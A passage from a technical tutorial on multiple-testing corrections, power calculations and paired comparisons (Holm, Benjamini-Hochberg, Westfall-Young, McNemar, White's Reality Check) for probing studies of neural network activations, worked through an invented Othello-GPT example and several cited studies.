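q₍ᵢ₎ = min over *j* ≥ *i* of (p₍ⱼ₎ × *m*/*j*)

Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the encoding with p = 0.009 gives 0.009 × 6/2 = 0.027, but the next encoding gives 0.012 × 6/3 = 0.024, so both get an adjusted value of 0.024. Holm multiplies the p-values, from smallest to largest, by 6, 5, 4 and so on, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The six adjusted values are then 0.006, 0.045, 0.048, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.20. The same rule explains why four of the 12 layers tested in *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) share an adjusted p-value of 0.183.

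### Step-down Westfall-Young

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, in which the encodings' lucky scores never coincide. The Westfall-Young method measures how often they do coincide. Its single-step form is the max-statistic or min-p test already described, and its step-down form adds Holm's idea of dropping encodings as they pass:

1. Run the search on 999 joint shuffles of the raw states, as before, but store the best score for each of the six encodings.
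2. Compare the highest real score with the highest of the six scores on each shuffle, and compute the p-value as usual.
3. If it is at most 0.05, declare that encoding decodable and remove it. Compare the next highest real score with the highest of the remaining five on the same shuffles.
4. Continue until an encoding fails.

If the encodings have different chance levels, the method uses p-values instead of scores, as in min-p. It requires all 999 × 6 shuffled scores, not just the six p-values in the table above, and the scores must come from joint shuffles. If two encodings are closely related, the same shuffle tends to give both a high score, so the highest of the six exceeds a given level on fewer shuffles. Shuffling each encoding separately would lose that advantage.

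*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* considers an extreme case in which the tests fall into *B* independent blocks and all the tests within a block are perfectly dependent. The best possible p-value threshold is then 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/*B*). For 120 tests in 10 blocks this is 0.0051, about 12 times the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0004. In the paper's simulations, which had ten real effects among 100 to 10,000 correlated tests, Westfall–Young detected 20% to 250% more of these effects than Holm, with the largest gains when there were many tests and high correlations.

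The team would gain less with its six encodings, because labels from black's viewpoint are nearly unrelated to labels from the viewpoint of the player to move, and the best-of-120 step already accounts for the overlap between layers. The gain would be larger if the team had tried many close variants, such as leads of one, two and three discs.

Westfall-Young gives weak control whenever the shuffles are valid. It also gives strong control if subset pivotality holds, meaning that the p-values of the uninformative encodings have the same joint distribution whether or not the network encodes the others. In a search over encodings, this condition holds if the labels of the uninformative encodings, taken together, are unrelated to the activations.

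With any of these methods, a rejected null hypothesis means only that a probe can decode the encoding better than chance. If the network encodes the disc lead, an encoding based on legal moves may pass the test too, because the number of legal moves may correlate with the disc lead.

### A headline or a screen

Which error rate to control depends on how the encodings that pass will be used. If the claim in a paper's title or abstract depends on one encoding, a single false positive would invalidate it, so the FWER is the right choice. If the team is looking for candidates to test again on new games, a few false positives waste only some computing time, so an FDR of 5% or even 10% makes sense because it detects more real effects.

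In the example, the team could test each of the five encodings that pass Benjamini-Hochberg on new games. This second round has a family of five tests, so Holm's first threshold would be 0.05/5. The team can't reuse the first-round games, because it used them to select the five encodings.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small language models compressed to fewer bits per weight, controls both the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate. It screened 436 comparisons with Benjamini-Hochberg, which kept 95 of the 127 that had p-values below 0.05. Its main claims rest on nine tests, fixed in advance, of whether compression affects two probes differently. Eight remained significant after Holm correction. The paper also lists statistics outside these two sets of tests, whose p-values it left unadjusted, so readers can give them less weight.

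Even a result that passes a strict correction can be too weak to use. *DECK* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, trained probes at four layers to tell correct from incorrect answers to trivia questions, then tested them on a different set of questions with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. Only layer 8 passed, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.51, just above chance (0.5). *DECK* treats this as weak evidence and does not consider the probe a usable detector.

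### Two misuses of the false discovery rate

The FDR guarantee applies to a whole list of results, not to one result picked from it. Suppose a team tests 20 encodings. Fifteen are trivially decodable, such as whose turn it is or whether the board is more than half full, and five are interesting but not decodable. All fifteen trivial encodings pass, so the smallest of the other five p-values only has to be at most 16/20 × 0.05 = 0.04. At least one of the five passes in about 18% of such studies. The FDR is still only 1.25%, because a false result is usually one of 16 reported. If the paper reports only the most interesting hit, its main result is false about 18% of the time.

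Picking the hit with the smallest p-value is usually safer than picking the one with the largest effect, because it tends to be the least likely to be false, but controlling the FDR doesn't guarantee this. In Robbani's search over 32 layers, the layer with the largest shift failed the correction in three cases while a layer with a smaller, steadier shift passed. For a headline, the team should use the FWER-adjusted p-value from the full family. In the example, the encoding "black, edge squares" passes Benjamini-Hochberg, but its Holm-adjusted p-value is 0.09, so it can't be a headline.

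Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, study what happens when researchers keep only some of the results selected by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In their toy example, the hypotheses form a tree, and keeping only the most specific results raises the share of false positives from 1/6 to 1/3. Any such selection preserves FWER control, because removing results from a list with no false positives cannot add one.

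The other misuse is to count neighbouring layers as separate discoveries. Suppose the team tests six encodings at 24 layers, which makes 144 tests. The network encodes one of them and a probe can decode it at every layer, which gives 24 discoveries. The next p-value then has to be at most 25/144 × 0.05, or 0.0087, compared with 0.00035 if nothing else had passed. If the other 120 tests were independent and had no real effect to detect, at least one would pass 65% of the time. The list would then typically hold 25 results, of which one (4%) is false. But those results would cover only two encodings, one of which is a false discovery.

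Neighbouring layers often give nearly the same measurement. In Robbani's study, the geometries of layers 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.90. Taking the best layer within each encoding first avoids counting such layers as separate tests, because each encoding then enters the family of tests once.

Another solution is Focused BH, by Katsevich and colleagues. The researcher fixes the filter in advance, for example by counting each encoding once however many layers pass. The procedure then estimates the share of false results as *mt* divided by the number of results left after the filter. With 144 tests and two encodings left, the cut-off has to be below 0.0007. Their proof covers independent and positively dependent p-values for filters like this one, where accepting more results never reduces the number kept.

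### Corrections in recent studies

In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) trained small networks to predict how well a protein variant works, given the amino acids at four positions. They then used ridge probes to see whether the activations encode interactions between positions. They first planned 17 tests, then added 40 comparisons of networks with different depths and fixed the list before looking at the depth results. Each test compares two designs over 20 training seeds, and they applied the Holm correction separately within four families of tests.

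| Family | Tests | p ≤ 0.05 before correction | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen variants | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Interactions of three or four positions in the predictions | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| The same interactions, probed in the last layer | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| Interactions of two positions, probed in the token representation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 57 | 18 | 11 |

Dividing the tests into families made little difference here, since Holm on all 57 tests together would have kept 10. The choice of error rate mattered more, because Benjamini-Hochberg within the same families would have kept 16. Adding tests to a family raised the adjusted p-values. One accuracy comparison's adjusted p-value rose from 0.687 in a family of three to 1.000 in the final family of 11, though it was far from significant in both.

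Two of the 11 results show why it is important to check the scores behind a significant difference. Deeper networks scored significantly better than shallow ones when a probe had to decode interactions among all four positions. But even for the deeper networks, the probe's R² was below zero, which means it did worse than always guessing the average.

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked models to list animals and studied switches between categories, such as from farm animals to sea animals. They translated activations at a middle layer into the words the model is inclined to produce. For four models, they tested at every second layer whether an animal that starts a new category is less active beforehand than one that continues the current category. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the layers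 of each model and counted each generated list as one observation.

Of the 60 layer tests, 55 were significant. All 55 p-values are below 0.0005, so they would also have remained significant under a Bonferroni correction. Most of the 55 form one unbroken run of layers in each model, so they are not separate findings. Two are isolated early layers where the effect goes in the opposite direction. Leckie and colleagues report the predicted effect in every model from layer 8 up, which is a sounder way to count it.

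A third approach, knockoffs, applies when a team has one target and many candidate variables inside the network. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used knockoffs to find which sparse autoencoder features in the language model Pythia-70M carry information about the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero.

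For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but is constructed without using the labels. A classifier then receives both the features and the knockoffs. The statistic W is the size of the feature's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. An uninformative feature is equally likely to have a positive or a negative W of a given size, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive ones are due to luck. The method selects every feature with W at or above the smallest *t* for which

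(1 + number of features with W ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with W ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

With a target FDR of 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features at a cut-off of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so more than 10% of the 129 selected features could be false positives, although Enkhbayar says researchers can report that at most 10% are. The other 383 features may still carry signal, since a feature can miss the cut-off for lack of data or because other features already supply its information. The FDR guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs mimic the features. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for at least one selected feature that is active on only 5% of the sentences. Choosing the 512 most active of 32,768 features doesn't inflate the results,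 because that step didn't use the labels.

A search over encodings has the reverse set-up, with one set of activations and many targets. Knockoffs therefore can't replace the procedures above, though a team could use them to find which features carry an encoding that has already passed.

### The cost in power

A common objection is that corrections remove real effects along with false ones. Palatucci and Carlson tested feature selection with an FDR of 5%. On brain scans with about 80,000 measurements and 40 examples per person, it selected no features. On colon cancer data with 2,000 genes, it selected fewer than ten. They concluded that the method is too conservative for data with very many features.

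The brain-scan result follows from the small number of examples. Palatucci and Carlson left one example out and split the rest equally between training and validation, so each classifier was tested on about 20 validation examples. The lowest possible p-value with 20 examples is 1/2²⁰, or 0.00000095. With 80,000 tests, a measurement can pass Benjamini-Hochberg on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.05/80,000, or 0.00000063. A single measurement whose classifier got all 20 examples right would have failed on its own. Two such measurements would have passed together, but a measurement with one mistake would have passed only if at least 33 measurements had no more than one mistake. Any method for identifying individual informative measurements would struggle with so few examples.

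More independent examples help most. If a probe has a true accuracy of 60% on a balanced target, a single test needs about 150 independent positions for an 80% chance of reaching significance. With a Bonferroni correction, the probe needs about 260 positions for six tests and 540 for 720 tests. If positions from the same game are correlated, more are needed. With five positions per game and a within-game correlation of 0.5, it takes 780 positions from 156 games to match 260 independent positions.

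A team can also commit to fewer tests in advance. Dropping from 720 tests to six halves the number of examples needed, provided the team chooses the layer and the penalty before it sees any scores. Braun's protocol for detecting benchmark questions in training data reduces all layers to one pre-registered statistic, so it needs no correction across layers. It applies Benjamini-Hochberg only when a study covers several benchmarks or models.

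Resampling accounts for overlap between tests, so it can need fewer positions than Bonferroni. If the team's 720 probes behave like 150 independent ones, a joint permutation test needs about 450 positions where Bonferroni needs 540. Resampling also needs fewer shuffles than applying Bonferroni to permutation p-values. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) ran 120 tests and required each p-value to be at most 0.01/120. A permutation p-value needs at least 11,999 shuffles to get that low. A max-statistic test over the same 120 comparisons can reach an adjusted p-value of 0.01 with 99 shuffles.

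## Testing whether one encoding is decoded better than another

The error-rate corrections show which encodings a probe can decode better than chance. A claim such as "the network represents the lead from the point of view of the player to move, not black's" also requires comparing two encodings. Suppose the invented team tests on 200 new positions. Its probe for "the player to move has more discs" gets 116 right (58%), and its probe for "black has more discs" gets 110 right (55%). The one-sided p-values are 0.014 and 0.09. Only the first is below 0.05, but the first probe got only six more positions right than the second.

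In *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) warned against treating such a pair of results as evidence of a difference. Gelman gives an example in a blog post with nearly the same title. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which could easily be due to chance.

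This mistake still appears in published papers. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* (2025) describes a study of lame cows in which pain thresholds rose significantly after a painkiller but not after a placebo. A direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference, yet the study's abstract presented the painkiller as effective.

A non-significant score is also weak evidence that a network lacks an encoding. The "black" probe got 110 of 200 right, so the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 48% to 62%, and it could be as good as the other probe.

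A shuffled-label test cannot show whether one encoding is decoded better than another, because it simulates a network that encodes neither variable, while a comparison has to allow for both being decodable. In Othello-GPT, black/white and mine/yours labels would both pass the test. The gap between their probe accuracies, 75.0% and 99.6%, is far too large for selection to explain, but most gaps are smaller.

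Recording the gap between the two probes on each shuffle doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling changes how much the gap varies. If two probes are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the *N* positions, the gap has a standard deviation of √(*d*/*N*). For two independent probes at chance, *d* is 50%, so the standard deviation on 200 positions is 5 points. If both have a true accuracy of 90%, *d* is at most 20% and the standard deviation is at most 3.2 points, so a test calibrated on shuffled labels would miss real differences.

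### The same search for both encodings

Suppose the network encodes neither variable, and the team tries one encoding at 24 layers with five penalties at each and the other at a single layer with a default penalty. If the team scores all the probes on the positions it used to choose among them, the extra attempts alone can raise the first encoding's accuracy to about 59%, while the second stays at 50%.

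A locked test set removes that inflation, but the comparison would still be unfair because the second encoding's probe is poorly tuned. Gao and colleagues found that choosing the penalty on validation data raised test accuracy by 3.5 points on average, so a baseline left at its default setting can lose by that much for reasons unrelated to the network.

Equal budgets alone are not enough either. If neighbouring layers give nearly identical scores for one encoding and quite different scores for the other, 120 attempts inflate the second more. The team therefore needs both equal searches and separate data for selection:

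1. Split the games into a training part and a test part, the same for every encoding.
2. For each encoding, try the same layers, penalties, token positions and seeds, and choose among them by cross-validation on the training games. Each encoding may end up with a different layer.
3. Refit each chosen probe on all the training games and run it once on the test positions.
4. For each test position, record whether each probe was right about its own label.
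5. Compare the probes position by position, and treat each game as one unit when estimating the uncertainty.

### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the team follows these steps and gets a clearer result on its 200 test positions. Call "the player to move has more discs" A and "black has more discs" B.

| | B's probe right | B's probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A's probe right | 110 | 30 |
| A's probe wrong | 14 | 46 |

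A's probe is right on 140 positions (70%) and B's on 124 (62%), a gap of 8 points. If the team treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of positions, the gap would have a standard error of 4.7 points and a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. Accounting for the pairing lowers the standard error to 3.3 points, because the probes tend to fail on the same positions, such as those where the two sides are almost level.

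McNemar's test uses only the 44 positions on which exactly one probe is right. If the probes are equally accurate, each of these positions is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The probability of 14 or fewer heads in 44 tosses is 0.0113, so the two-sided p-value is 0.023.

This exact version is somewhat too strict because the number of heads can only be a whole number. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared it with alternatives in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and preferred the normal approximation and the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Both give a p-value of 0.016 here. The team should choose a version before it sees the counts.

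The p-value is valid only if the team chose which two encodings to compare before looking at the test scores. Suppose the team instead used B as the baseline, tested its other five encodings against it, and reported A because A did best. The Bonferroni correction would then multiply 0.023 by five, giving 0.11. The team could have avoided the correction by using the training games to choose A.

These figures treat the 200 positions as independent, but the positions come from only 40 games. To account for this, the team can use a sign-flip test. For each game, they subtract the number of positions where only B's probe was right from the number where only A's was. The test then randomly flips the sign of each game's difference. If the position-by-position differences have a correlation of 0.25 within a game, the design effect is 2, and the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.09 instead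 of 0.016, before any correction for choosing A among five.

A confidence interval for the gap is more informative than the p-value. The team can draw 40 games at random with replacement, keep all five positions from each, recompute the gap, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of these gaps. With the same design effect of 2, the interval would run from about −1 to 17 points, compared with 2 to 14 points if the positions were independent.

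### The best of many candidates against a baseline

Bonferroni treats false positives in the five comparisons as if they never occurred together, but the comparisons share a baseline. If B's probe does badly on the test positions by chance, all five candidates look better. Economists face the same problem when they try thousands of forecasting rules on one price history. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) proposes a test for this, with the null hypothesis that even the best candidate is no better than the baseline.

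White resamples the test results instead of shuffling labels. Adapted to the invented study, the procedure works like this:

1. For each candidate, give every test position +1 if only the candidate's probe is right, −1 if only B's is, and 0 otherwise. Average over the 200 positions to get the candidate's gap, and store the largest of the five gaps.
2. Draw 40 games at random with replacement, keeping all the positions of each game and using the same draw for every candidate.
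3. Recompute each candidate's gap on the drawn games and subtract its real gap. Store the largest of the five results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of stored results that are at least as large as the largest real gap.

Subtracting the real gaps in step 3 imposes the null hypothesis. The resampled gaps scatter around the real ones, so the subtraction leaves the scatter expected if every candidate were exactly as good as B. This null hypothesis allows both A and B to be well above chance, which a shuffled-label test doesn't. Using one draw for all candidates preserves the correlations between them.

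White's data were daily returns, which may depend on earlier days, so White resampled blocks of consecutive days with random lengths to preserve the dependence within each block. In a probing study, examples from the same game or about the same entity form a natural block.

The test is one-sided because it checks only whether a candidate beats the baseline. If the five gaps correlate at 0.5 and the positions are independent, the test gives the 8-point gap a p-value of about 0.03, while a one-sided Bonferroni correction on the same normal approximation gives 0.04. With a design effect of 2, the Reality Check gives about 0.14. For five candidates, the choice of resampling unit therefore matters much more than the choice of correction.

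The correction matters more in longer searches. White built a linear model from every set of three among 29 trading indicators based on past prices, 3,654 models in all. Each model predicted whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall on each of 758 days. The best model was right on 54.7% of the days, against 50.8% for a baseline that used only the average past return. Its p-value was 0.0036 when the model was tested alone and 0.204 after the Reality Check correction. Many of the models made similar forecasts, so the correction was equivalent to one for about 63 independent models. Bonferroni would have given a p-value of 1 because it doesn't adjust for this similarity.

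Researchers can also add candidates later. To do so, they need the largest gap so far, the largest result from each resample, and the random seed that generated the resamples, but not the earlier candidates' predictions. They can then update the p-value, as long as they didn't design the new encoding by studying the test scores.

The Reality Check has some limits in a probing study:

- B has to be fixed in advance. If the team picks whichever baseline makes A look best, the test does not correct for that choice.
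- Hopeless candidates reduce power. Step 3 treats an encoding 30 points below B as if it were equal to B, so its scatter can still raise the stored maximum.
- The probes stay fixed, so the result applies to the trained probes and not to the procedure that trained them. Corradi and Swanson (2011), in *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions*, review versions that account for error in the fitted models.
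- White's proof covers models scored on a holdout set. White thought an extension to cross-validated scores plausible but left it unproved.

### Encodings with different numbers of classes

Comparing counts of right and wrong answers is unfair when one encoding has more classes, because its probe has a harder task. Suppose a two-class probe is right 70% of the time and an eight-class probe 45%, and the classes are equally common. Their chance-corrected scores are 0.40 and 0.37, so the raw gap of 25 points nearly disappears. McNemar's test doesn't apply to these rescaled scores, so the team bootstraps over games, recomputing both scores on each draw and taking the difference.

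The rescaled score can still mislead. In the earlier example of eight bands, both probes perfectly predicted which side was ahead, but the eight-class probe scored 0.14 and the two-class probe scored 1.

A better comparison tests how well both probes predict the same state, which side is ahead. The team can add up the eight-class probe's probabilities for the four bands on each side and predict the side with the higher total. Both probes' answers can then go into one McNemar table. In the example, both are right every time.

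In Othello, knowing whose turn it is lets us convert each "mine" or "yours" prediction into a "black" or "white" prediction that is correct exactly when the original was. The 99.6% and 75.0% therefore measure success at the same task. However, the conversion relies on knowing whose turn it is, which the black/white probe is not given.

If neither encoding can be converted into the other, the team can measure how many bits of information each probe extracts by subtracting its cross-entropy from the entropy of the labels. The eight equally common bands have an entropy of 3 bits. A probe that identifies only the side and spreads its probability evenly over that side's four bands has a cross-entropy of 2 bits, so it extracts 1 bit. The perfect two-class probe also extracts 1 bit. But two probes can extract the same number of bits about different aspects of the game, so a common target is preferable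 where one exists.

### How many test positions a gap needs

Let δ be the true gap between two probes and *d* the share of positions on which exactly one is right. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level, McNemar's test needs about

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²))² / δ²

independent positions. The table gives the results for three values of *d*, including the 22% of the worked example.

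| Share of positions on which only one probe is right | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 310 | 80 |
| 22% | 4,300 | 690 | 170 |
| 40% | 7,800 | 1,250 | 310 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many positions. With 22% disagreement, five positions per game and a design effect of 2, the team would need about 70 games to detect a gap of 10 points, 275 for 5 points and 1,700 for 2 points, but it has only 40. A Bonferroni correction for five candidates raises the 690 independent positions needed for a 5-point gap to about 1,030. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to do such calculations in the free program G*Power.

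The share *d* has to come from a small pilot study. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied how much data is needed to compare two probes, in *On the data requirements of probing*. They estimated power by simulation, repeatedly drawing part of the test data, running McNemar's test, and counting how often the result was significant. They aimed for a power of at least 80%.

They probed for the tense of a sentence using BERT's activations and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The gap was 3.2 points on the largest test set. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect this gap reliably, but 4,096 was enough. The formula above gives about 1,700 if *d* is 22%, which is between those two sizes. For a gap of about 13 points between BERT and a deliberately damaged copy, 256 test sentences were enough. They also compared a linear probe with a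 small neural network on a word-order task. This comparison still lacked power at about 16,400 sentences, and they concluded that the two did not differ detectably.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a rule for the size of the training set. It uses the gap from the pilot study and a theorem from learning theory to calculate how many examples bring each probe within half that gap of its best possible accuracy. If both probes are that close, their order can't reverse. However, the rule can recommend far more data than necessary. For BERT against GloVe, it recommended from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot sample, but about 16,000 were enough in practice.

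The recommended sample size varies so much because it depends on the square of an uncertain gap. The pilot gaps in that comparison ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points. They were averages of absolute differences, which are above zero even when two probes are equally good, so a small pilot can suggest a gap that doesn't exist. A team can plan more safely by choosing the smallest gap that would matter to its claim and looking up the sample size for that gap.

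Zhu and colleagues leave comparisons across different tasks as an open problem because McNemar's test needs paired data. Comparing target encodings is easier because every test position has a label under each encoding.

### Testing the leader against the runner-up

To show that an encoding is the best one, researchers have to compare it with its strongest rival, not just a weak baseline. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (July 2026) made this comparison for language models. It probed three models and a set of fixed word vectors for relations between nouns, such as "is a kind of" and "is the opposite of", and scored each probe by how much it exceeded a probe trained on random vectors.

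For each relation and each metric, the study tested every model against the best of the others. It also tested whether each model did better on one relation than on the rest. With 15 combinations of relation and metric, four models and two kinds of test, the study ran 120 tests, each with a threshold of 0.01/120, or 0.000083. Testing every model as a possible leader is sound because the correction then also covers the choice of leader.

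But the paired test had too few pairs to reach this threshold. The study repeated its cross-validation ten times with new random folds and used the ten scores per model as data points. A paired permutation test randomly swaps the two models' scores within each repetition, so ten repetitions allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. The p-value can't fall below 1/1,024, or about 0.001, which is 12 times the threshold, so no difference between two models could have passed, however large. The study drew a million random permutations, but these only repeat the same 1,024 patterns.

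Fourteen repetitions would allow a p-value as low as 0.00006, but they would all use the same words, so they would show whether a lead depends on how the folds were drawn but not much about whether it would hold for other words. The "opposite" relation, for example, has 137 pairs of word senses however often the researchers redraw the folds. For the same reason, a team comparing encodings should resample its games instead of its cross-validation runs.
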